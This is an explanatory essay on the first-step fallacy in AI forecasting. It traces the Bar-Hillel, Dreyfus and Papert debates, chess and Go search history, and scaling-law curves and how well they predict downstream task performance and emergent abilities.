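# How to judge whether early AI progress will lead to full success

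## What a first success does and does not show

When a new artificial intelligence (AI) method soon does part of a job, people often disagree about whether the rest will follow. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Critics who had taken the delay as a sign that digital computers would never succeed were also wrong.

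People who make these arguments often confuse a method, a field and a goal. A method is the technique being judged, such as searching ahead through possible chess moves. A field is everyone working towards the goal, using any technique, so a field can succeed after a particular method has failed. The goal must specify in advance a level of performance and a range of cases, and full success means reaching that level across the whole range. The first-step fallacy is concluding from a limited early success that the same method will reach the final goal.

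### Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Mitchell

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, originated the idea that going from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. He organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and later lost faith in the project, having watched researchers solve the easy problems first. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel complained about colleagues who get a computer to do something new and then treat the remaining steps as "an exercise in technical ability". Bar-Hillel thought they were wrong to see the first step as the larger one.

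Bar-Hillel told a cybernetics symposium in October 1967 that if a chess program plays the first six or seven moves well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest of the game well. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports that Seymour Papert of MIT had just told the same audience about a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt that played like a talented person with two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered by the book, within about a second each time, until he deliberately chose a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that Bar-Hillel could see he would win. Programmers can store answers for the opening in advance, so good play there is weak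 evidence of how a program will handle positions for which it has no stored answers.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. Bar-Hillel accepted that the first step led towards the goal and disputed only how far there was left to go. Dreyfus replied that nobody should call something a first step without reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would reach the goal, and that the AI programs of the 1960s might even be "strides in the opposite direction". He later defined the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. He also liked to quote his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

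*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies both the definition and the monkey to narrow and general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people see a machine do one amazing thing and assume that the whole field is that much closer to a machine that can do everything. She cites press and company statements that presented the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger. Deep Blue did reach full success at chess, but the continuum fallacy is to count that success as progress towards a different goal, general intelligence.

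### The inference, premise by premise

Spelled out, the move from "it does some of this" to "it will do all of this" needs four premises:

1. The goal stays fixed.
2. The method stays the same.
3. The solved cases resemble the unsolved ones.
4. No obstacle lies between them that the method cannot get past.

Both sides have been careless about defining the goal. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. After Greenblatt's program beat him, he protested that he had only been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts this episode and objects that Dreyfus had ruled out "significant developments" without giving a criterion of significance, so nobody could tell whether Greenblatt's program counted. General intelligence is even less clearly defined. Salvaggio (2026), in *The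 Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes the claim, made in a *Nature* commentary, that language models already have it. If informed people cannot agree whether anyone has achieved general intelligence, it is hard to see how an early result could show that a method is on its way there.

Programmers rarely leave a method unchanged for long. Bar-Hillel concluded from his game, as Forbes reports it, that Greenblatt had learned to write better programs from the program's failures. After enough such changes, a later success may be due more to the field than to the original method. How much change is too much depends partly on how the method is described. The machine of 1997 still searched a tree of moves and scored the positions it found, as the programs of the 1960s did, but on vastly faster hardware. If the method is described as "search", it was sufficient,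 but this is much less clear if it is described as "following up only a few plausible moves", which is how the simplest practical programs of the 1960s saved time. Anyone applying a test therefore has to choose the description first and keep to it.

Ross Quillian's Semantic Memory Program of the 1960s is a good example for the third premise. It stored the meanings of words in one large linked network and held definitions of 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky of MIT estimated that it contained a few hundred facts, guessed that great intelligence would need a million, and admitted that nobody knew how the method would do with a bigger store. Dreyfus asked whether the database grows linearly or exponentially as one adds entries, which seems exactly the right question. Success with sixty words is a fair guide to sixty thousand if each new word adds about as much to the database as the last, but a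 very poor one if each adds more than the one before.

The fourth premise is about something the full job requires but the early cases don't. Mitchell gives the expert systems of the 1980s as an example. These programs applied rules written by human specialists, and they failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on common sense that they never thought to write down. An obstacle like that can go unnoticed as long as the demonstrations stay within the specialty.

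The inference is reasonable if all four premises hold, and the fallacy is to assume that they do. A conclusion reached this way can still be true. The Bullshit Machines, an online course on language models, mocks the habit of excusing each present failure with a promise that the models "will only get better", and puts mathematics first in its list of failures. By late 2026 AI models were proving theorems that had been open for decades, so the promise came true for mathematics, even though it may have been badly argued when people made it.

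### Three outcomes and two starting points

After a method's first success, three outcomes are possible. The method may reach the goal with more work, the goal may be reachable only by another method, or the goal may be unreachable.

Sceptics and enthusiasts alike tend to overlook the possibility that a goal is reachable, but not by the current methods. In a footnote, Dreyfus has a fifteenth-century alchemist urge his colleagues on by arguing that, although their transformations of base metals are still at a low level, no one has ever demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle on the way to the philosopher's stone. Physicists have since made minute quantities of gold from other elements, but they needed particle accelerators, and no amount of further alchemy would have achieved it.

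Dreyfus's own view of AI also belongs in that middle category, although people often remember him as saying that machines could never think. His report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), argued that some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. He defined the method very broadly, as digital computing in general, and said it would not suffice.

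Papert distinguishes four kinds of barrier to progress. A Turing barrier is an absolute limit on what any finite machine can do, so it puts the goal out of reach for every digital computer. A theory barrier comes from the current state of knowledge and usually means that somebody has to find another method. An economic barrier is a lack of money or computing capacity, and a people barrier is a lack of talented researchers. With either of these, the present method may still be adequate. All four barriers can look alike from outside, because in each case the results stop coming.

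The starting assumption matters a good deal here. Dreyfus assumes there is no reason to think progress towards AI is happening until somebody supplies one. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, starts from the opposite assumption in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). He takes AI to be the study of how far cognition is computable. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Leaving physical limits aside, he concludes that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason" to think AI won't succeed.

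These positions could both be true. Rapaport denies that anyone has proved the goal unreachable, while Dreyfus denies that anyone has shown a given method to be progress toward it. Rapaport's argument leaves open whether any particular method will work, and the alchemist could have made the same argument. Dreyfus's demand for a reason to expect success is fair, but the lack of one isn't evidence of failure. Together, the two arguments leave a starting probability of success above zero and below one, which then has to be updated on evidence.

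### Papert's reply to the charge of stagnation

Dreyfus's evidence was a recurrent pattern he saw in the field of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", which he traced through game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1957 Simon and two colleagues had a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic. Two years later they had a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver, but by their own account its problems of organisation remained largely unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had done well on simple theorems, expected in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

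Papert's reply to Dreyfus, an MIT memo from January 1968, is very rude, but much of it is right. His most serious charge is that Dreyfus takes the failure of one algorithm as proof that the problem has no solution. Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation was also out of date, because he had drawn most of it from a 1963 anthology of the very earliest work. It was thin as well, because the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Dreyfus had also contrasted the slow arrival of machines that read print with the rapid progress of the moon programme, but Papert pointed out that the moon programme had about 10,000 times the research budget.

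He also argues that outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation. Early aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while later contributions came from metallurgists and mathematicians who could not have built one. A field that has moved on to technical sub-problems will produce fewer spectacular results, so an amateur will think it has stalled.

This last argument seems weaker than the others. It may well describe AI in 1968, but the leaders of a research programme that really was stuck could make the same argument. Greenblatt's program did not settle the matter at the time. It could beat Dreyfus, who was apparently a weak player, but it lost four games and drew one in its first tournament, according to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, pointed out that slow progress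 can be a sign of impenetrable barriers, or it can be a normal part of overcoming hard problems.

### What a useful test has to do

A test is useful only if programmes that go on to succeed pass it more often than those that go on to fail, however high the pass rate among the successes.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take 100 research programmes, of which 20 will eventually succeed, so that the prior probability of success is 20%. Suppose that 80% of the eventual successes pass the test, and 40% of the eventual failures. Then 16 successes pass (80% of 20) and 32 failures pass (40% of 80). Of the 48 programmes that pass, 16 succeed:

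P(success | pass) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

In this example, a programme that passes the test is still twice as likely to fail as to succeed, even though four out of five winners pass the test and most losers fail it. Failing the test is more informative. Only 4 of the 52 programmes that fail it go on to succeed, or about 8%.

How much a pass raises the probability of full success depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which here is 80 to 40, or 2. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% would take a ratio of 4, with only 20% of the failures passing. Raising it to 90% would take a ratio of 36, with only about 2% of the failures passing. Research programmes are untidy, so few tests of them are likely to separate successes from failures that well.

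The same arithmetic applies to the first success. Suppose every programme that reached its goal had an early success, and so did 90% of the failures that people argued about. An early success then raises the probability of full success from 20% to about 22%. It would look like much stronger evidence if the failures included every idea that never worked at all, but nobody disputes the prospects of those ideas.

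The test of smooth returns is whether performance improves along a steady, predictable curve as people add compute, data or effort. Dreyfus was asking for something like it when he asked about Quillian's database, and so was Papert when he objected that Dreyfus never considered what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. The test of remaining errors is whether the mistakes still left are of a new kind that more of the same input will not remove, because fixing them requires something the method lacks. The last test, from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, is whether researchers' changes to a programme lead to new predictions that come true or only patch its failures. Dreyfus thought AI researchers were only patching failures each time they announced another first step.

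## Smooth improvement with compute, data and effort

The test of smooth returns is to plot a method's errors against one of its inputs, fit a curve, and extend the curve to see whether it reaches the goal and how much of the input that would take. If the curve reaches the goal with an amount somebody can supply, the early success is some evidence that full success will follow.

### The curve and what its exponent costs

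The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the error or, for a language model, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. C is the input, for example the number of calculations used in training. E is the floor that L approaches but never goes below. A is the reducible error, L − E, when C equals one unit. The exponent a determines how quickly L − E shrinks as C grows. Multiplying C by k always multiplies L − E by k^(−a).

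If reducible error is proportional to the input raised to the power −a, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the input. That is 4 times the input when a = 0.5, and about a million times when a = 0.05. Both curves are smooth, and both become straight lines on log-log axes once you subtract the irreducible error. But ten times the compute removes 68% of the reducible error when a = 0.5 and only 11% when a = 0.05, so knowing that a system improves smoothly is of little use until you know the exponent.

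### Compute, data and researcher effort

Compute and data are fairly easy to count, in operations and in examples or words, but their effects are harder to separate. If researchers add compute without adding data, the performance curve flattens early, and they can easily mistake a shortage of data for a limit of the method.

Researcher effort is the hardest of the three to measure, because it has no natural unit. Hours worked are a poor measure, since one good idea can be worth more than years of routine work. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives an example. Early chess programs often stopped looking ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces and misjudged who was winning. Quiescence search addresses this by following the captures until the position settles down. It multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, but an early measurement showed that it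 was worth as much as searching four moves deeper, which can take a thousand times as much computation. This one idea was therefore worth a few hundredfold increase in compute.

Effort is also hard to vary on purpose, because you can run the same program on twice the hardware but can't repeat a past decade of development with twice as many programmers. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) assume that labour changed slowly enough to neglect. Their example is the US weather agency, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. This doesn't seem to support the assumption very well, since most of those people were presumably not writing forecasting models.

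### Four conditions

To get from "the curve is smooth" to "the method will succeed", four things have to be true:

1. The curve is smooth.
2. It holds beyond the observed range.
3. Its floor lies below the goal.
4. The goal is affordable.

A method can succeed without improving smoothly first, and then the test gives no advance sign of success. A machine that breaks a cipher by trying every key shows no improvement until it finds the right one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it broke the US government's standard cipher in 56 hours.

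Weather forecasting shows why a steady trend can't always continue. Thompson and colleagues find that the error in three-day temperature forecasts has fallen by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. The error was 3.0 degrees in 2017. At that rate, about nine more tenfold increases would bring it to zero, and since error can't be negative, the improvement has to slow at some point.

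A floor on the error rate can be just as hard to see in early results. Suppose a program's error rate is 0.05 + 0.2·C^(−0.5), where C is the input as a multiple of the starting amount, and the goal is 1%. The error falls from 25% to 15% with four times the input and to 10% with sixteen times, which looks like excellent progress. With ten thousand times the input, it is still 5.2%. The method never reaches the goal because the error always stays above 5%, even though the curve is smooth and the formula holds for any amount of input.

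Finally, full success may require an impractical amount of input. If error falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, cutting it from 10% to 1% takes 10^20 times as much input.

### Chess, from "saturation" to Deep Blue

In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that Greenblatt's chess program "seems to have reached a point of saturation". Greenblatt had kept improving it, but it had lost every tournament game it played in the previous two years, which did not surprise Dreyfus.

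Dreyfus describes people adding only one input, programming effort, to one program over a couple of years. Apparently nobody had studied how the same kind of program would do on a much faster machine. According to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), the earliest attempts to relate playing strength to computing power date from 1978. So in 1972 the test would have supported neither Dreyfus nor the optimists.

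Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories then ran a properly controlled experiment. He had built Belle, the strongest chess machine of the early 1980s, and he made it play against a copy of itself that looked one ply (a single move by one player) further ahead. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in results was due to the extra search.

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, or 76% for a lead of 200. In Ken Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, Belle gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply of search over depths of three to eight plies, with no sign of a slowdown. In a larger experiment the next year, with Joe Condon, Belle gained 217 points per ply over depths of four to nine, with a hint of flattening from six plies onwards.

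Heinz points out that these matches, at 20 games each, were far too short to settle anything. The five-ply Belle, for example, scored 14½ points out of 20 against the four-ply version. That corresponds to a lead of about 170 rating points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 430. Several other teams got similar averages from similarly small samples. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) put the deeper program's usual score in chess at roughly 80% of the points, while in Othello and checkers each extra ply helped less than the one before.

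Heinz estimated that it would take at least 1,000 games per match to detect diminishing returns, and then played 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of up to 12 plies. The returns did diminish, because at greater depths the copy that searched further ahead won a smaller share of its games and drew more, though it lost about as often. So the relation that programmers had relied on for twenty years was not quite a straight line. By then Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, so this hardly mattered for the original goal.

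Ken Thompson had been fairly relaxed about this. He recalled in 2005 that he had known the curve must level off, but not where. He also recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s, when Belle was searching about eight plies, which suggested that a program searching 12 or 13 would be world class.

One of Hsu's aims for his group's chess machine, Deep Thought, was to see how well a machine like Belle would play if it ran a thousand times faster. By 1990 Deep Thought was examining 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of 2552, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) used a rule of thumb that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points and multiplied the number of positions by about six. They expected a successor, more than a thousand times faster, to play its first game in 1992, and thought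 the speed alone might well make it stronger than any human. By their rule, a thousandfold gain in speed is worth nearly four plies, or about 770 points. That would have put the successor some 500 points above Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who was rated about 2800.

They were about right on the hardware and too optimistic about nearly everything else. Deep Blue did not meet Kasparov until 1996. The match was tied after four games, but Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, the team put speed second to fitting as much adjustable chess knowledge as it could onto the chips. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, a gain of roughly 80 to 150 points by the 200-point rule, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge instead.

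The 1997 machine examined about 200 million positions a second and looked about 12 plies ahead, extending to around 40 along forcing lines. It won the match on 11 May by 3½ points to 2½. The old rule relating speed to playing strength would have predicted about five points out of six for a machine some 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but the shortfall fits an earlier result. In 1984 David Levy, an international master, beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by playing to its weaknesses, although their strength was comparable. The curves relating speed to strength had come from machines playing themselves or ordinary tournament opponents. To beat someone who could study the machine and adapt, the team needed extra effort as well as extra compute.

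Even so, I think chess counts as a success for the test. Someone applying it in the early 1980s would have had a measured rate of improvement and rough estimates of the remaining gap and the cost of closing it, and would have expected a world-class machine around the end of the century.

### Why combinatorial explosion stopped some programs and not others

In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed many of AI's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has to consider b options at each step must consider b^n sequences of n steps, so a method that works well on small problems soon becomes impractical on larger ones.

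Marvin Minsky had already warned in 1961, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that trial and error becomes impractical as the space of possibilities grows and each attempt takes more resources. The General Problem Solver ran into this problem. Its program took up much of the computer's memory, and its growing data structures soon exhausted the rest. Its creators retired it in 1967.

Chess has the same exponential growth in computation, so that growth can't be the whole explanation. Chess differed in how many steps remained. Hardware was also improving exponentially, which offsets the growth in computation. If computing power doubles every two years, each further step takes 2·log₂(b) years, whether it is the first or the tenth. For chess, with b at about 6, that is 5.2 years per ply, or roughly 40 rating points a year. Thompson and colleagues calculated an actual average of 37.6 points a year from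 1957 to 2019.

Greenblatt's chess program played at the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, which was 1,300 points short of a champion. Closing that gap would take six and a half more plies of search, or 34 years, which puts the victory in about 2001, four years later than it actually happened. This calculation is made in hindsight, using a rate of improvement that nobody knew in 1967, but it shows that the gap was not unusually large for a technology growing so fast.

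Now suppose a problem solver faces the same kind of explosion but is 20 steps short of the problems people care about, with ten options at each step. (These numbers are invented.) It would need 10^20 times the computing power, which would take 133 years to reach.

Two other things helped chess programs. A chess program that runs out of time can still score the positions it has reached and play a decent move, whereas a program searching for a proof has no usable result until it finds one. Chess programmers also reduced b with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a good opponent would never allow. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, but with pruning each extra ply multiplied the search time by only about six. Without pruning, searching those six and a half plies would have taken 68 years.

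So the size of the explosion depends partly on the method. In theorem proving, Simon's program relied on rules of thumb and proved 38 of 52 theorems. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without using any rules of thumb.

### Go

The same approach didn't work for Go for decades, even though the game looks suited to it. After one move by each player there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Even with ideal pruning, each ply in Go multiplies the work by about 19, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds only a little over two plies, compared with nearly four in chess. Go programs also lacked a good way to score an unfinished position. Counting the pieces gives a useful estimate in chess, but the value of a Go stone depends on which groups will eventually survive, and nobody managed to write down good rules for that.

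In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's chess victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. His forecast was quite reasonable for chess-style search, but it failed because people changed the method.

Computer Go changed in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. To evaluate a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts how often each side wins, rather than scoring the position by rules. It spends more time on the moves that are doing well. Programs soon played as well as an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine board. DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined this search with neural networks that learned from games which moves to consider and how to judge a position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history,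 4–1 in 2016.

Hardware mattered here too. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But more hardware would have helped the Go programs of 1997 much less. Go is a case where the field succeeded but the method failed, if the method is defined as "search with hand-written scoring". If it is defined as "tree search" in general, the method succeeded after two large additions. Under either definition, a forecast made in 1997 by extending the curve would have been wrong by most of a century, because the test can only extend the curve of a method that already exists.

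### How much of the progress computing power explains

Thompson and colleagues studied the role of computing power in chess, Go and three fields that matter more to the economy. For each, they collected records of performance and the computing power used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Observations |
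|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go (since 1990) | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% | 33 |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that linear improvement requires exponential growth in computing power, and contrasts this with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go the contrast is smaller than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ten times the compute goes with a gain of 242 points, which multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. The odds therefore follow a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.6.

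The shares in the table may overstate the contribution of computing power, because it rose year after year alongside performance and everything else that was improving, including algorithms. Thompson and colleagues say that their figure for computing power includes the algorithm changes needed to make use of it. They also mention that a modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. This suggests that better algorithms have helped a great deal, which fits poorly with an 88% share for computing power in chess.

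The main support offered for the causal reading is experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a model does better with twice the computing time before they ask for a bigger machine. Such experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show that it caused 88% or 94% of the improvement. The protein-folding result rests on five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which differed in much more than their computing power. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers dropped three others for poor or sparse data and removed a trend for wells getting harder to find.

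The slope for Go is almost the same as the slope for chess, although Go programmers changed their method twice and chess programmers mostly kept theirs. Go results are much more scattered, typically missing the trend line by about 400 rating points, compared with 180 in chess. A whole field's progress can look steady even when its methods change, so the trend is poor evidence about any one method. Ken Thompson's self-play matches were small, but they held the method fixed, which the test requires.

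### From learning curves to scaling laws

Machine learning researchers can measure improvement more easily than chess programmers, because they can train the same system on increasing amounts of data and plot the curve in an afternoon. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used such curves to choose between networks for recognizing handwritten digits. Training a network on the full set of digits was slow, so they trained the candidates on small samples, fitted a power law with a floor to the results, and predicted which candidate would do best on the full set. Their formula was essentially the one above, with the number of training examples in place of C.

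In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied a simple language task, choosing the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Researchers at the time typically trained on a million words or less. Banko and Brill trained on up to a billion, and all the learning methods they tried were still improving at that size. A researcher who stopped at a million words to look for a better algorithm would have given up on adding data much too early.

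In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that the same pattern held across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. At those rates, halving the reducible error takes between about 7 and about 20,000 times as much data. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not seem to change the exponent. If that holds generally, a better design gives a one-off improvement, and the exponent depends on something else, perhaps the task itself.

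Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for language models in 2020, and some of their trends held across more than seven powers of ten. Loss fell smoothly with model size, data and compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, the high-compute case in the example above. They fitted their main curves without a floor, but noted that loss must eventually level off because nobody can predict text perfectly. These curves only describe loss, and Hu, Pan and colleagues note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that performance on individual tasks can plateau or get worse while loss falls smoothly.

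In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in its training text. Kaplan's group had recommended using most of any extra compute for bigger models. Hoffmann's group found that size and data should grow together, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly, with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement to fairly mundane causes, such as which parameters Kaplan's group counted and how it tuned its training runs, and that the advice from Hoffmann's group has held up well.

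The fitted formula was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the curve again. They got a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 from Hoffmann's group. The published fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had found 20 by two other approaches and had used that figure. The corrected fit gives about 20. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding the published numbers made the fit less accurate still.

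The difference of 0.13 in the floor matters because it changes the estimate of how much improvement is left. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original fit leaves about 0.23 of reducible loss and the corrected one about 0.16.

The corrected formula also shows how a shortage of data can look like a limit of the method. With 10 billion tokens, no model gets below a loss of about 2.28, however large it is. With 100 billion tokens, the limit is about 2.01. Someone who only enlarged the model would see the loss level off smoothly at a higher value than the method could reach with more data.

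The floor on the loss also changes how much compute an improvement takes. On the corrected fit, halving both reducible terms takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, and since compute grows roughly as the product of the two, about 49 times the compute. Kaplan's exponent gives a million times the compute. These figures are compatible because the first is for halving only the part of the loss above the floor, while the second is for halving the whole loss on a curve with no floor. Either figure therefore needs to be quoted with a statement of which loss is being halved.

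Hoffmann's error could be corrected. A harder problem, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), is that very different curves can fit the same points about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted four sets of published training results in the standard way, then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well and compared their predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute in the data. For a given target loss, the highest estimate of the compute required was between 14 and 146 times the lowest. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit, and a better search would narrow it. But in artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. If compute doubled every two years, a factor of 14 would move the date of reaching the target by nearly eight years, and a factor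 of 146 by more than fourteen.

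## Whether smooth curves predict success on real tasks

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program. So the smooth-returns argument also depends on a falling loss leading to better results on downstream tasks, the ones people care about.

Hu and colleagues measured how much error comes from converting loss into accuracy. They used a standard S-shaped curve for the conversion and gave it each model's true future loss, so any error had to come from the conversion itself. Across 66 tasks, the curve's predictions were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. That is worse than it sounds, because accuracy on many of these tasks varied little between models. On one set of school science questions, the curve was off by 3.2 points, while always guessing the average accuracy of past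 models was off by 5.3. A neural network trained on the records of earlier training runs had an average error of 1.99 points across the 66 tasks, although it was given only the first fifth of each new run. The network used the losses on individual tokens, so averaging those losses seems to discard useful information.

### How many tasks improve predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether performance followed a simple curve as loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, larger models did worse, performance rose and then fell, results were too noisy to extrapolate, there was no trend, or performance improved little and then jumped suddenly.

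The pattern depends on how researchers run the test, so the 39% is not a general success rate. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed a different trend there. Performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in the first study but improved cleanly in the second, which offered a different number of answer choices. A set of yes-or-no reading questions showed no trend in the second study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On one question-answering task, the better of two training datasets became the worse one when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages.

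Apple researchers got much better results later that year by leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and C is training compute. The curve was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 calculations and used to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On 11 of 12 well-known benchmarks (standard tests), the average prediction was within 10% of the true accuracy. The exception was a coding test, where an error of 13% was only 1.5 percentage points because accuracy was so low. A more flexible curve with a bend came within 10% on 10 of the 12. In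 a separate comparison, methods that predict the loss first and then convert it into accuracy had average errors above 6%, against about 2% for the direct power law, apparently because the errors of the two stages compound.

Krajewski and colleagues also tested how much compute the fitted runs need for a reliable forecast, using cut-offs from 6 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 calculations. The direct power law's error stayed low across a wide range of cut-offs, while the two-stage methods needed far more compute. But the minimum differs from task to task, so no single amount of compute guarantees a reliable forecast.

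The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Apple team kept the mix of training data fixed, picked popular benchmarks, and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Models it trained on web text alone did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Performance can be quite predictable once a method clearly works on a task, as long as nobody changes the training recipe. But disputes about early progress often start before then, when the method barely works.

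### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that some abilities of language models are "emergent", meaning that small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among these abilities. If abilities appear this suddenly, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve, and a score of zero is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit.

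Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes this by treating the test result as how often an underlying score exceeds a threshold. That frequency can rise sharply while the score itself climbs steadily.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives no credit unless all ten are right. The model's loss on each token is 0.8 at first and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so if mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss). (These numbers are invented.)

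| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 50 such questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about one right. The next two would get about 7 and 18. The score seems to rise suddenly from near zero, although the loss follows the same power law throughout. In this example the accuracy also follows the Apple team's formula exactly, because −log Q is ten times the loss per token.

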